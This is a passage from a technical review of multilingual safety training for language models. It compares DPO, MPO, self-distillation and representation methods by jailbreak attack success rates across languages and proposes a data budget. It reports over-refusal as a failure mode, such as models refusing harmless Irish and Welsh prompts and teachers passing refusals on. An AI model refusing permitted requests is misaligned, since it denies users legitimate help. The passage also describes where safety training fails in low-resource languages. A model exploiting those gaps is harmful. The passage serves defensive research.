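| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, but this may be due to the training method rather than model size. The researchers trained all the parameters of the two small models but, to save computing power, under 2% of those in the larger ones.

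The study also offers an explanation for the transfer. In mGPT, the researchers found 36 neurons (out of 196,608) that became active on toxic prompts in many languages and made toxic words in several languages more likely. English training reduced these neurons' activity in every language. When the researchers manually reduced the neurons' activity, without any training, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1.

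Transfer was weakest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining. Li and colleagues could predict much of this difference with bilingual sentence retrieval, a test that used only 200 sentence pairs. The test takes the model's internal representation of a sentence in, say, Hindi and finds the closest match among English sentences. If that match is usually the correct translation, the model represents the two languages similarly. Retrieval accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity, so it accounts for about half of the variation between languages. The researchers couldn't test any low-resource languages because their toxicity classifier didn't support them.

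### English and Italian

Safety gaps can occur even in languages with plenty of web text. Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, compared English-only SFT with bilingual SFT in English and Italian, using small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models. English-only training sometimes failed to make the models safer in Italian, and it made some of them worse. Adding Italian data did not fix this, since bilingual SFT repeatedly did worse than the other methods they tried. Changing the instructions in the prompt was generally more effective.

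This is a reason for caution about the RefusEU figures, in which English-only DPO cut the 8B model's Italian ASR from 64.32% to 2.86%. Both studies tested Italian, but they used different models and training methods.

### Languages left out of training

MSafeTemp allows a broader test of transfer because its test set includes languages that are not in its training set. *How I Aligned Your Model* trained three instruction-tuned models with SFT and then DPO, and compared the 43 non-English languages in the training data with 16 unseen ones. The table shows average ASR on translated prompts.

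| Model | Trained languages, before | After | Unseen languages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

The unseen languages ended at most 1.2 points above the trained ones. Many of them have close relatives in the training data, such as Bosnian (Croatian and Serbian), Galician (Portuguese and Spanish) and Urdu (Hindi). But Basque and Georgian have none, and Apertus still ended at 1.7% in Basque and 1.3% in Georgian.

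In Apertus, two unseen languages did much worse than the rest. The ASR fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa. Without these two, the unseen average would be 1.4%, close to the 1.1% for trained languages. The training data included Swahili, which is related to Zulu, but that wasn't enough to bring Zulu's ASR down to the level of the other languages.

Training on data in a language wasn't always enough either. The training data included Amharic, yet Olmo's attack success rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Perhaps Olmo's Amharic was too poor at first for it to give harmful answers, and the training improved its Amharic more than its safety.

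Some of the transfer may also be a general tendency to refuse. Llama's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.0% to 14.8% in Irish and from 2.9% to 13.3% in Welsh, neither of which was in the training data. The researchers didn't train a model on English alone or on only a few languages, so it's unclear how many of the 44 languages were necessary.

### What could reconcile the findings

The starting model probably explains a good deal of the difference in results. Llama 3.1 had learned to refuse before other developers removed its refusals, and a few thousand RefusEU pairs may have been enough to bring that behaviour back. MSafeTemp also started from models that already refused most harmful requests, whereas Shen and colleagues started from a base model that had never learned to refuse in any language.

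Differences in **pretraining coverage** fit most of the results. The languages that RefusEU calls low-resource have far more text online than Kamba or Igbo. Latvian, Hausa and Zulu did worst in the newer studies, and the languages with the least pretraining text did worst in Li and colleagues' experiment. Oppong and colleagues also measured weak refusal signals in languages such as Hausa, which is consistent with this pattern. This is only a correlation, though, and no study here narrowed the gap by changing the pretraining text.

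**Toxicity and refusal are different tasks.** A model can produce less toxic text by making certain words less likely, and the neurons behind those words seem to work across languages. To refuse, it has to recognise what the user wants, and a request for bomb-making instructions may contain no toxic words. RefusEU also tested toxicity, and the 8B model trained on English-only data had the lowest rate (0.99%) while the one trained on balanced data had the highest (2.23%), compared with 18.12% before training. So English data may be enough to reduce toxicity in a model where it isn't enough for refusal.

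**Model size** has the least clear effect. English-only data worked better for the 8B Llama than for the 70B one, the opposite of what we would expect if larger models share more between languages. The 8B model's tendency to answer in the wrong language may explain this. Models of similar size can also differ greatly. After MSafeTemp training, the attack success rate in Amharic was 1.3% for Apertus 8B but 23.1% for Olmo 3 7B.

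It is therefore reasonable to start with English data, but the model should be tested in other languages before English data is considered sufficient. How much more data a language needs depends on the model, so a small experiment on that model is more informative than results from another one.

### A plan for 10,000 examples and 20 languages

Suppose a team is limited to 10,000 safety examples and has to serve English and 19 other languages. Half of the examples are harmful prompts with refusals, and half are harmless prompts with helpful answers. The test prompts are kept separate from these examples. The team also mixes in 30,000 to 57,000 general examples, so safety examples make up 15% to 25% of the total. That share is in line with MSafeTemp and with Aakanksha and colleagues' experiments, but no study seems to have established the best share.

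An equal split would give every language 500 examples. That is reasonable for a team that can't run a pilot, but it probably gives too many examples to languages that English data already helps, and it may waste others on languages the model hardly understands.

The pilot uses 3,000 examples, all of which go into the final training set:

1. Run the baseline test in all 20 languages, including the comprehension check. Also run the sentence-retrieval test with 200 parallel sentences per language.
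2. Make 2,000 English examples. Translate 1,000 of them into five other languages, with 200 in each. Choose two languages that the model handles well, two that it handles moderately and one that it handles badly.
3. Train model A on the 2,000 English examples. Train model B on the 1,000 untranslated examples plus the 1,000 translations. Both models then see the same requests for the same number of steps, and only the languages differ.
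4. Repeat both runs three times with different random seeds, and test all six models in all 20 languages.

With 400 harmful test prompts and an attack success rate near 10%, the margin of error is about 3 points. Smaller differences in a single language aren't a good reason for the team to change its budget, especially if they vary between seeds.

Before the pilot, the team can pencil in the following allocation:

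| Languages | Number | Examples in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Model handles them well | 8 | 200 | 1,600 |
| Model handles them moderately | 7 | 500 | 3,500 |
| Model handles them badly | 4 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Reserve | – | – | 1,300 |

These numbers are a judgement, because no published study seems to show how ASR falls as the number of examples per language grows. The middle group gets the most because the model knows those languages well enough to learn from the data but may not pick up refusals from English. The pilot then corrects the allocation:

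| Result in a language | Likely meaning | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Model A is nearly as safe as in English and answers in the right language. | English data transfers. | Keep it at 200 examples. |
| Model B is clearly safer than A, and B had data in this language. | Data in the language helps. | Raise it to 600 or more. |
| Model B is clearly safer than A, but B had no data in this language. | Another pilot language is helping. | Add examples in that language first, then retest. |
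| Neither model improves, and the model can't restate the prompts. | The model lacks ability in the language. | Stop at 200 and consider another base model or an English pivot. |
| ASR is low, but the model refuses harmless prompts or answers in English. | The improvement is partly false. | Add harmless prompts with answers in the language. |

For example, if English data turns out to be enough for half of the middle group, cutting three of those languages from 500 examples to 200 each frees 900 examples for the others.

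For the remaining examples, the team should use different requests in different languages instead of translating the same few hundred into all of them. A language with 200 examples has only 100 harmful prompts, or about seven for each of 14 categories of harm, so the model has to rely on transfer from other languages for most kinds of request. The team should also count examples by category, since they can be unevenly distributed. RefusEU, for example, has 350 training examples per language for violent crime but only 35 for suicide and self-harm.

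After the main training run, the team repeats the baseline test and uses the 1,300 reserved examples for the languages in which the model is still least safe, provided it understands them. If an extra 300 examples make no difference in a language, the team should stop buying data for it and try another method.

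## Using the model's English answers to teach other languages

Several training methods try to extend a model's reliable English refusals to languages such as Swahili, so that less depends on the quality of the data in those languages. One was designed to cope with the noise in machine-translated answers that makes DPO less effective. Another was designed to work without written answers.

### Why noisy pairs weaken DPO

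Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed DPO as a simpler replacement for RLHF. For a prompt $x$, let $y_w$ be the preferred answer (usually a refusal in safety training) and $y_l$ the rejected one. Each answer $y$ has an "implicit reward", $r(y)$, and the loss depends on the difference between the two rewards:

$$r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)\big]$$

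Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the frozen copy gives to it, so the reward measures how much more likely training has made the answer. The setting $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the copy, $\sigma$ again converts a number into a probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data.

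DPO gives each pair a weight of $\sigma(\text{reward of } y_l - \text{reward of } y_w)$, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly count the most. If training has gone well and the preferred answer's reward is 2 higher in a typical pair, that pair gets a weight of 0.12. Now suppose that in another pair the translator has turned "break into a car" into "get into a car" but kept the refusal as the preferred answer. If the model correctly gives the helpful answer a reward 2 higher than the refusal's, that pair gets a weight of 0.88, more than seven times as much. The weighting concentrates training on what the model has yet to learn when the data is clean, but bad translations cause it to concentrate training on the translator's mistakes.

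Translation can also garble both answers, and the model then learns to prefer one piece of broken Swahili to another.

### MPO: matching the gap in English

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use the model's English preferences to set a target for other languages. Their method, multilingual reward gap optimization, starts from a quantity they call the reward gap:

$$\text{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

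Here $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens, so the gap compares the average log-probability per token of the safe answer with that of the unsafe one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 1.58 in English, 0.60 in Arabic and 0.05 in Swahili, and the model failed on 9%, 15% and 57% of 100 harmful prompts, respectively. Two other models showed a similar, though not perfect, pattern.

Here, "failed" means that the model gave anything other than a safe, relevant reply to a harmful prompt. Zhao and colleagues count a garbled or irrelevant reply as a successful attack, as does the main study of self-distillation discussed below. Both report this failure rate as ASR, and it can be far higher than the share of harmful answers.

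MPO trains the gap in the target language, $\text{RG}^t$, towards the gap in the dominant language, $\text{RG}^d$, which is usually English:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta\,\text{RG}^t - \text{RG}^d\right)^2\right] \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert h^d - h^d_{\text{ref}}\right\rVert^2\right] \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_1 + \mathcal{L}_2$$

The model in training supplies $\text{RG}^t$ and the frozen copy supplies $\text{RG}^d$, so the target stays fixed. Here $\beta$ only scales the target-language gap. The second term, $\mathcal{L}_2$, is the retention term, which penalises any difference between the model's internal representation of the English prompt at its last token, $h^d$, and the frozen copy's.

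The following table uses invented numbers for one prompt in English and Swahili, with $\beta = 1$. Each cell is an answer's average log-probability per token.

| | Refusal | Harmful answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, frozen copy | −8 / 10 = −0.8 | −120 / 50 = −2.4 | 1.6 |
| Swahili, before training | −40 / 20 = −2.0 | −168 / 80 = −2.1 | 0.1 |
| Swahili, after training | −24 / 20 = −1.2 | −200 / 80 = −2.5 | 1.3 |

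The first loss term falls from $(0.1 - 1.6)^2 = 2.25$ to $(1.3 - 1.6)^2 = 0.09$. The retention term starts at zero because the model is initially identical to the frozen copy. If training moves the English representation by a squared distance of 0.05, the total loss ends at 0.14.

Dividing by length is essential because harmful answers tend to be much longer than refusals. Without it, the gaps before training would be 112 in English and 128 in Swahili, making Swahili look safer. When the researchers removed the division from MPO, Llama's failure rate was 45.13%, higher than with no training.

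Unlike DPO, MPO has a finite target. If the Swahili gap overshot to 2.0, the squared error would pull it back towards 1.6. (The paper's appendix says that the model would then keep or widen the gap, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

### How well MPO worked

The researchers took 100 harmful English prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with safe and unsafe answers. The model wrote its own English refusal to each prompt, and the dataset supplied the harmful answer. The researchers used Google Translate to translate the prompts and answers into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, which made 700 pairs including the English originals. MPO uses answer pairs in each target language, although Lemofouet and colleagues describe it as not requiring them. It takes the strength of the preference from English.

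The table shows average failure rates on MultiJail in English and five other languages.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.91% | 10.95% | 37.62% |
| SFT | 22.28% | 10.11% | 35.24% |
| DPO | 14.65% | 10.64% | 36.03% |
| MPO | 5.98% | 6.77% | 30.32% |

DPO cut Llama's failure rate in Chinese from 20.32% to 3.17% but hardly changed it in Swahili (37.78% to 37.14%). MPO lowered the Swahili rate to 10.79%. For Qwen2.5, which often writes irrelevant text in Swahili, MPO lowered the rate only from 98.10% to 92.38%.

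The best evidence that MPO tolerates noise comes from a test in which the model translated the preference pairs itself. DPO plus an extra term that rewards the preferred answer raised Llama's failure rate in Bengali from 49.52% to 80.00%, while MPO on data from the same source lowered it to 8.89%.

MPO may not need a separate English target for each prompt. The researchers also trained Llama towards a fixed gap of 1.58, the English average. They call the gains limited, but this version's failure rate was 5.13%, slightly better than MPO's 5.98%. It scored 5.17 on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, compared with 5.25 for MPO. Raising the fixed gap to 2.0 cut failures to 2.12% but lowered the MT-Bench score to 4.47. Most of the benefit may therefore come from choosing a target of a sensible size, which can conveniently be taken from English.

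The choice of teaching language still matters. When Bengali gaps were the target, Llama's failure rate rose to 58.20%. For Qwen2.5, which is strong in both Chinese and English, Chinese was the better teaching language (30.32% compared with 35.61%).

### From translated answers to no answers

In self-distillation, a model learns from its own output. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models through Self-Distillation from Resource-Rich Languages*, used it to improve general ability. Their method, SDRRL, works as follows:

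1. The model answers a set of English questions. The training set mixes these answers with the dataset's reference answers.
2. A translation system puts the questions and answers into the target language, and an automatic filter drops poor translations.
3. The model trains on all four combinations: English or translated questions, with English or translated answers.
4. Some words in the questions switch language, and a small set of ordinary translated sentences helps to offset errors from the translation system.

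SDRRL trains the model with SFT. On a reading test in 14 languages, Llama 2 7B scored 50.58% after SDRRL and 48.28% after SFT on translated reference data. When the researchers left out the model's own answers, the SDRRL score fell to 48.59%, so those answers accounted for most of the advantage. The study didn't test safety, but later safety studies used SDRRL as a baseline.

SDRRL still needs a translator to produce good Swahili answers. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* removes that step with a method called multilingual self-distillation (MSD). Two copies of one model receive different inputs:

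| | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt in the target language | Yes | Yes |
| The same prompt in English | No | Yes |
| Instruction to reason in English and answer in the target language | No | Yes |
| Changes during training | Yes | No |

The additional information makes the teacher much safer than the student. On MultiJail, Llama 3 8B failed on 21.21% of prompts without it and 3.75% with it. Training then teaches the student to behave the same way without the English version.

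In the on-policy version, the student writes an answer, and at each step the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token. In the off-policy version, the teacher writes the answer. Both versions minimise the same loss, shown here for one answer of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde{w}_t \; D_{\text{KL}}\Big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x, x^{*}, C, y_{<t})\Big)$$

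The target-language prompt is $x$, its English version is $x^{*}$, the instruction is $C$, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. The student's and teacher's probabilities are $p_S$ and $p_T$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much they differ:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_v p_S(v)\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

Suppose only two first tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer. The teacher assigns them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the student assigns them 30% and 70%. The divergence is 1.03. If training moves the student to 80% and 20%, the divergence falls to 0.04.

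MSD needs every prompt in both English and the target language, but it doesn't need a dataset of answers, because the model generates the text and the teacher's probabilities are the training signal.

The weight $\tilde{w}_t$ is largest where the teacher is confident and the student gives the teacher's most likely token a low probability. This emphasises the tokens that decide whether an answer is a refusal. The weights average 1 over an answer, so they shift the emphasis without changing the overall scale.

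### MSD results

The researchers trained four models on XSafety prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. They tested on MultiJail in those four languages and six others: Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese. For the methods that need answers to train on, GPT-4o wrote one safe and one harmful answer to each prompt, in the prompt's own language. SDRRL followed its usual procedure. The table shows average failure rates over all ten languages.

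| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.26% | 21.68% | 22.03% | 21.21% |
| SFT | 15.59% | 17.08% | 26.03% | 8.48% |
| DPO | 14.13% | 19.53% | 18.70% | 8.44% |
| SDRRL | 16.25% | 14.16% | 11.18% | 12.61% |
| MPO | 14.86% | 12.44% | 19.68% | 11.84% |
| MSD, off-policy | 10.41% | 9.90% | 8.86% | 2.92% |
| MSD, on-policy | 5.94% | 10.04% | 2.48% | 2.03% |

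On-policy MSD cut Llama 3's failure rate in Swahili from 69.52% to 4.13%, although the training data had no Swahili. With DPO, the rate was 53.33%.

After off-policy MSD, Qwen3 still failed on 63.81% of Swahili prompts, but most of these failures were invalid replies (57.14% of prompts) rather than unsafe ones (6.67%). In the paper's example, the model's English reasoning identifies the request as harmful, but its Swahili reply is incoherent. Self-distillation can transfer the decision to refuse, but it can't give the model Swahili skills it doesn't already have.

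The researchers also varied the extra information that the teacher received in on-policy training. MMMLU is a multilingual test of general knowledge.

| What the teacher sees besides the prompt | Qwen3 8B failures | Llama 3 8B failures | Llama 3 8B score on MMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No MSD training | 21.68% | 21.21% | 48.17% |
| A correct refusal | 11.71% | 11.55% | 18.58% |
| English prompt only | 15.59% | 6.98% | 30.31% |
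| Instruction only | 11.59% | 8.00% | 34.56% |
| English prompt and instruction | 10.04% | 2.03% | 48.16% |

Showing the teacher a finished refusal sharply lowered Llama 3's general knowledge score. The researchers suggest that the student learned a shortcut to refusing. Giving the teacher both the English prompt and the instruction made the model safer without lowering that score.

The weights mattered less. Without them, the failure rate was 11.09% in Qwen3 and 3.33% in Llama 3, still well below MPO's. Replacing the frozen teacher with one that moved 5% of the way towards the student at each update raised Qwen3's failure rate to 35.49%, probably because the teacher absorbed the student's mistakes.

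MSD reduces data costs but needs more computing. The researchers estimate that GPT-4o's answers cost $650 for SFT and $1,200 for preference methods, and that translating answers for SDRRL cost $450. They put MSD's cost at $0, excluding the cost of translating prompts. Training Llama 3 for one pass through the data on one graphics processor took 2.10 hours with MSD and 1.35 hours with DPO. When each method had 30 minutes of training, MSD still had a lower failure rate, 2.69% compared with 11.09% for DPO.

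### Where the two studies disagree

In the MPO paper, MPO beat DPO on all three models. In the MSD study, MPO beat DPO on MultiJail for only one of four models, Qwen3. On a second test, which used 500 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts in the same ten languages, it beat DPO on three of the four.

Cleaner data could explain why DPO did better in the MSD study, where GPT-4o wrote the answers directly in each language. If MPO's main strength is tolerance of bad translations, it helps less when there are few of them. But another result from the MSD study fits this explanation less well. When a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the answers, MPO's failure rate on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts rose from 9.08% to 13.04%, a larger increase than DPO's (18.90% to 21.28%). MPO still failed much less often than DPO on the weaker data.

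DPO's good MultiJail result for Llama 3 also came at a price. Its MMMLU score fell from 48.17% to 41.53%, while MPO's was 47.87%.

The size of MSD's lead over SDRRL depends on the judge. When GPT-4o graded Qwen3's answers to the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, the failure rates were 9.12% for SDRRL and 7.62% for on-policy MSD. When GPT-5.5 graded the same answers, the rates were 4.61% and 4.21%, too close to rank the two methods. MSD outperformed the untrained model with every judge.

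MPO's gains in one paper can't be reliably compared with MSD's in the other, even for the same model and test set. Before any training, Qwen2.5 7B failed on 73.02% of MultiJail's Bengali prompts in the MPO study and 34.92% in the MSD study, so the set-ups differed enough to halve the rate. Each team also ran the competing methods itself and may have tuned its own more carefully. An independent comparison would therefore be more useful than either paper's table.

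### What the methods need and how they fail

| Method | Prompts | Answers in the target language | What the model must do in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | In the target language | A preferred and a rejected one | Nothing |
| SDRRL | English, with translations | Translations of the English answers | Answer well |
| MPO | Parallel | A refusal and a harmful answer | Clearly prefer the refusal |
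| MSD | Parallel | None | Refuse, and follow the instruction to answer in another language |

Answer pairs for DPO or MPO can come from the model's own answers in the target language as well as from translation. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025), a model already trained with DPO in English writes several answers in another language, such as Spanish. It then scores them with its own implicit reward, using the English version of the prompt, and the scores determine the Spanish preference pairs. The study covers general preferences, so the method's value for safety is untested.

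**Errors in English spread to other languages.** If the model slightly prefers the harmful answer to an English prompt, with a gap of −0.4, MPO will train the Swahili gap towards −0.4 as well. DPO would at least train the model towards the safe answer, because its target doesn't depend on what the model prefers in English. A teacher that refuses harmless questions in English will pass that on too, and the MSD paper acknowledges that its teacher may over-refuse. It therefore makes sense to remove prompts that the model handles badly in English and add harmless prompts that it answers well.

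Copying a separate teacher model can go wrong in the same way. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Lemofouet et al., 2026) found that training on a teacher's answers made models less safe, by up to 16.6 percentage points. The paper attributes the decline to borderline examples, weaknesses inherited from the teacher, and forgetting. Removing the borderline examples reduced or reversed the decline, but some loss of reasoning ability remained.

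**This method can't teach refusals that the model doesn't already give in English.** If the model doesn't refuse a prejudiced question about the Badjao in English, there is no refusal to use for training in Filipino. Natively written prompts therefore help only if the model refuses their English translations. A team can easily check this by running the translations through the model first, and can then write answers by hand for the ones it gets wrong.

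**Translation errors can pair a harmful prompt with a harmless one.** With the mistranslated car prompt, MPO applies the reward gap for the harmful English request to the harmless Swahili question. In MSD, the teacher receives both versions and may refuse because of the English. If it does, the student learns to refuse the Swahili question, which is the only version it receives. Self-distillation removes the need to check translated answers, but speakers of each language still have to check the translated prompts.

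Before training with MSD, a team can test the teacher's prompt on the model in each target language. If the teacher fails often in a language or can't write it coherently, the student is unlikely to do much better. Across the four models, the teacher's average failure rate on MultiJail ranged from 0.32% to 5.82%, and the on-policy students' rates ranged from 1.7 points lower than their teachers' to 4.4 points higher.

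## Aligning internal representations and editing weights

Some methods work on a model's internals instead of training it on example answers in each language. They make its representations of prompts in different languages, such as Swahili and English, more similar, or change only the weights that seem to produce refusals. These methods can require much less data, but they need access to the weights, so only the developer of a closed model can use them on it.

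### Evidence for a shared refusal signal

These methods depend on refusal working similarly across languages inside the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found good evidence that it does. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages. For each language, they took the difference between a model's average activations on the two kinds of prompt. These differences, called refusal directions, were nearly parallel across languages. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma 2 9B stopped the model from answering harmful prompts in most other languages.

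The models still failed more often outside English because they separated harmful from harmless prompts less clearly. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. Yoruba was the exception to the transfer. Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful Yoruba prompts, and strengthening the English direction in Gemma reduced its compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%.

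Two 2026 studies suggest that Yoruba is not an isolated case. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B. Strengthening the English direction cut compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at layers 35 to 40, but the study had extracted the English direction at layer 30. A method that checks only one fixed layer could therefore miss the Bashkir direction.

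Oppong and colleagues found that Llama retained 27% of the English refusal signal in Swahili, far more than in Twi, Hausa or Amharic. But in Mistral and Qwen2.5, the Swahili signal pointed slightly in the opposite direction, so its strength depends on the model as well as the language. These figures come only from layer 16, so they may understate signals that are stronger in other layers.

A team can check its own model with little data before choosing a method. Wang and colleagues extracted each language's direction from only 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts.

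### The multilingual consistency loss

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, add a term to ordinary safety training that rewards a model for representing translations of a prompt in the same way. The English prompts need answers, but the other languages need only translated prompts. For each prompt in $m$ languages, the method works as follows:

1. Run every version through the model and take the hidden state (the activations at one layer) of the last prompt token. The default is the final layer.
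2. Pass each hidden state through a linear projection, which the model learns during training, and scale the result to length 1.
3. Stack the resulting vectors as the columns of a matrix $Z$.
4. Calculate the singular values of $Z$, $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_m$, which measure how strongly the vectors lie along each of the matrix's main directions.

If all the vectors lie on one line, only $\sigma_1$ is above zero. The loss for one prompt applies a softmax to the singular values and rewards the model for making the largest one dominate:

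$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\sigma_1/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(\sigma_j/\tau)} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the softmax favours the largest value, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the usual loss for SFT, DPO or a similar method, calculated on the English data.

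With two languages, the singular values depend only on the cosine $c$ between the two vectors, and for positive $c$ they are $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$. At temperature 1 and $c = 0.2$, the loss is $-\log\big(e^{1.095}/(e^{1.095}+e^{0.894})\big) = 0.60$.

| Cosine | Singular values | Loss at $\tau = 1$ | Loss at $\tau = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.095 and 0.894 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 1.378 and 0.316 | 0.30 | 0.005 |
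| 1.0 | 1.414 and 0 | 0.22 | 0.001 |

At temperature 0.2, raising the cosine similarity from 0.9 to 1.0 barely improves the training objective, while at temperature 1 training still pushes the vectors closer together. This matches the experiments, in which higher temperatures made models safer but could damage their multilingual ability, and Bu and colleagues favour 0.2.

### How well the consistency loss worked

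The researchers used 2,835 training examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, and GPT-4o translated the prompts. The ten training languages were English, Chinese, Russian, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish. The safe rate and its variance in the table come from 180 held-out prompts in these languages. MultiJail covers five of these languages and five that were not in the training data: Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese.

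| Model and training | Safe answers | Variance between languages | MultiJail ASR, trained languages | MultiJail ASR, new languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 60% | 13.14 | 17.27% | 8.06% |
| English DPO | 66% | 12.44 | 10.54% | 3.62% |
| DPO with consistency loss | 96% | 0.07 | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| Gemma 2 9B, before | 82% | 6.97 | 4.38% | 4.13% |
| English DPO | 82% | 6.52 | 2.73% | 2.79% |
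| DPO with consistency loss | 97% | 0.02 | 0.32% | 0.38% |

A variance of 13.14 in the paper's units corresponds to a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, and a variance of 0.07 corresponds to less than 3 points. Pairwise agreement in Qwen rose from 0.50 to 0.97. The consistency loss also beat MPO and SDRRL, which Bu and colleagues trained on the same source data. The SDRRL comparison is doubtful, though, because that model's score on MMLU, an English knowledge test, fell from 76.37% to 31.57%.

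Qwen gave safe answers to only 6% of the held-out Swahili prompts before training and 4% after MPO, yet the MPO model's ASR on MultiJail in Swahili was just 0.32%. The judge for the held-out prompts gave a score out of 10 for safety and helpfulness, so it probably marked garbled Swahili down, while the MultiJail judge had a separate label for invalid replies.

With the consistency loss, the share of safe responses in Swahili rose to 93%. Bu and colleagues report that the trained model often answers prompts in low-resource languages in English, so part of this rise may come from readable English refusals replacing garbled Swahili.

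The study didn't measure over-refusal, which matters here because the consistency term only pulls translations together, without pushing harmful prompts away from harmless ones. The training data probably contains few harmless requests, since every pair consists of a preferred safe answer and an unsafe one.

The effect on general ability depended on the model. Qwen's score on MMMLU-lite, a shortened version of MMMLU, fell from 55.16% to 52.66%, while Gemma's rose from 49.25% to 54.61%. English MMLU scores changed by less than one point for both models.

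Stronger versions of the constraint reduced multilingual ability more. Without the linear projection, Qwen's safe rate rose from 96% to 98%, but its MMMLU-lite score fell to 47.35%. Directly maximising the cosine similarity between every pair of languages had a similar effect. Applying the loss at a middle layer preserved more multilingual ability than applying it at the final layer, but improved safety less.

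Bu and colleagues also ran a rare direct test of whether translation quality affects safety training. They trained Qwen on three versions of the same prompts: GPT-4o translations, translations from Meta's open system, and GPT-4o translations in which they had damaged 30% of the sentences. The safe rate was about 96% to 97% for all three, but the MMMLU-lite score was 52.66% with the GPT-4o translations, 47.81% with those from Meta's system, and 45.84% with the damaged ones.

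The researchers conclude that safety is less sensitive to translation noise than general ability is. The model may instead have learned to refuse broadly, largely regardless of the prompt's content. Testing it on harmless prompts in the same languages would help distinguish these explanations. The original test also doesn't measure the effect of badly translated answers, since the method doesn't use any.

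### Swapping layers between two models

Fine-tuning a model for a language such as Bengali may make it less safe. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) repair such a model by combining it with a second copy of the same base model. They train the first copy (the language expert) on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary examples in the target language, and the second (the safety expert) on 2,000 English safety examples. Combining the two needs no further training.

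Each layer of a language model has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP module, which processes each token separately. For each module $i$, the researchers measure how far training moved the weights, relative to their original size. They then express this as a share of the expert's total change over all modules:

$$d_i = p_i^{\text{safety}} - p_i^{\text{language}}$$

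If $d_i$ is above 0.001, the combined model uses the safety expert's weights for that module. If it is below −0.001, the model uses the language expert's weights, and otherwise it uses the average of the two. For example, if a module accounts for 2.0% of the safety expert's total change and 1.5% of the language expert's, $d_i$ is 0.005 and the combined model uses the safety expert's weights. A simpler version chooses weights for whole layers.

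The table shows average ASR on MultiJail prompts in Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, according to the guard model Qwen3Guard.

| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Language expert | 37.8% | 32.3% |
| English safety expert | 16.0% | 21.6% |
| One model trained on both datasets | 26.0% | 25.8% |
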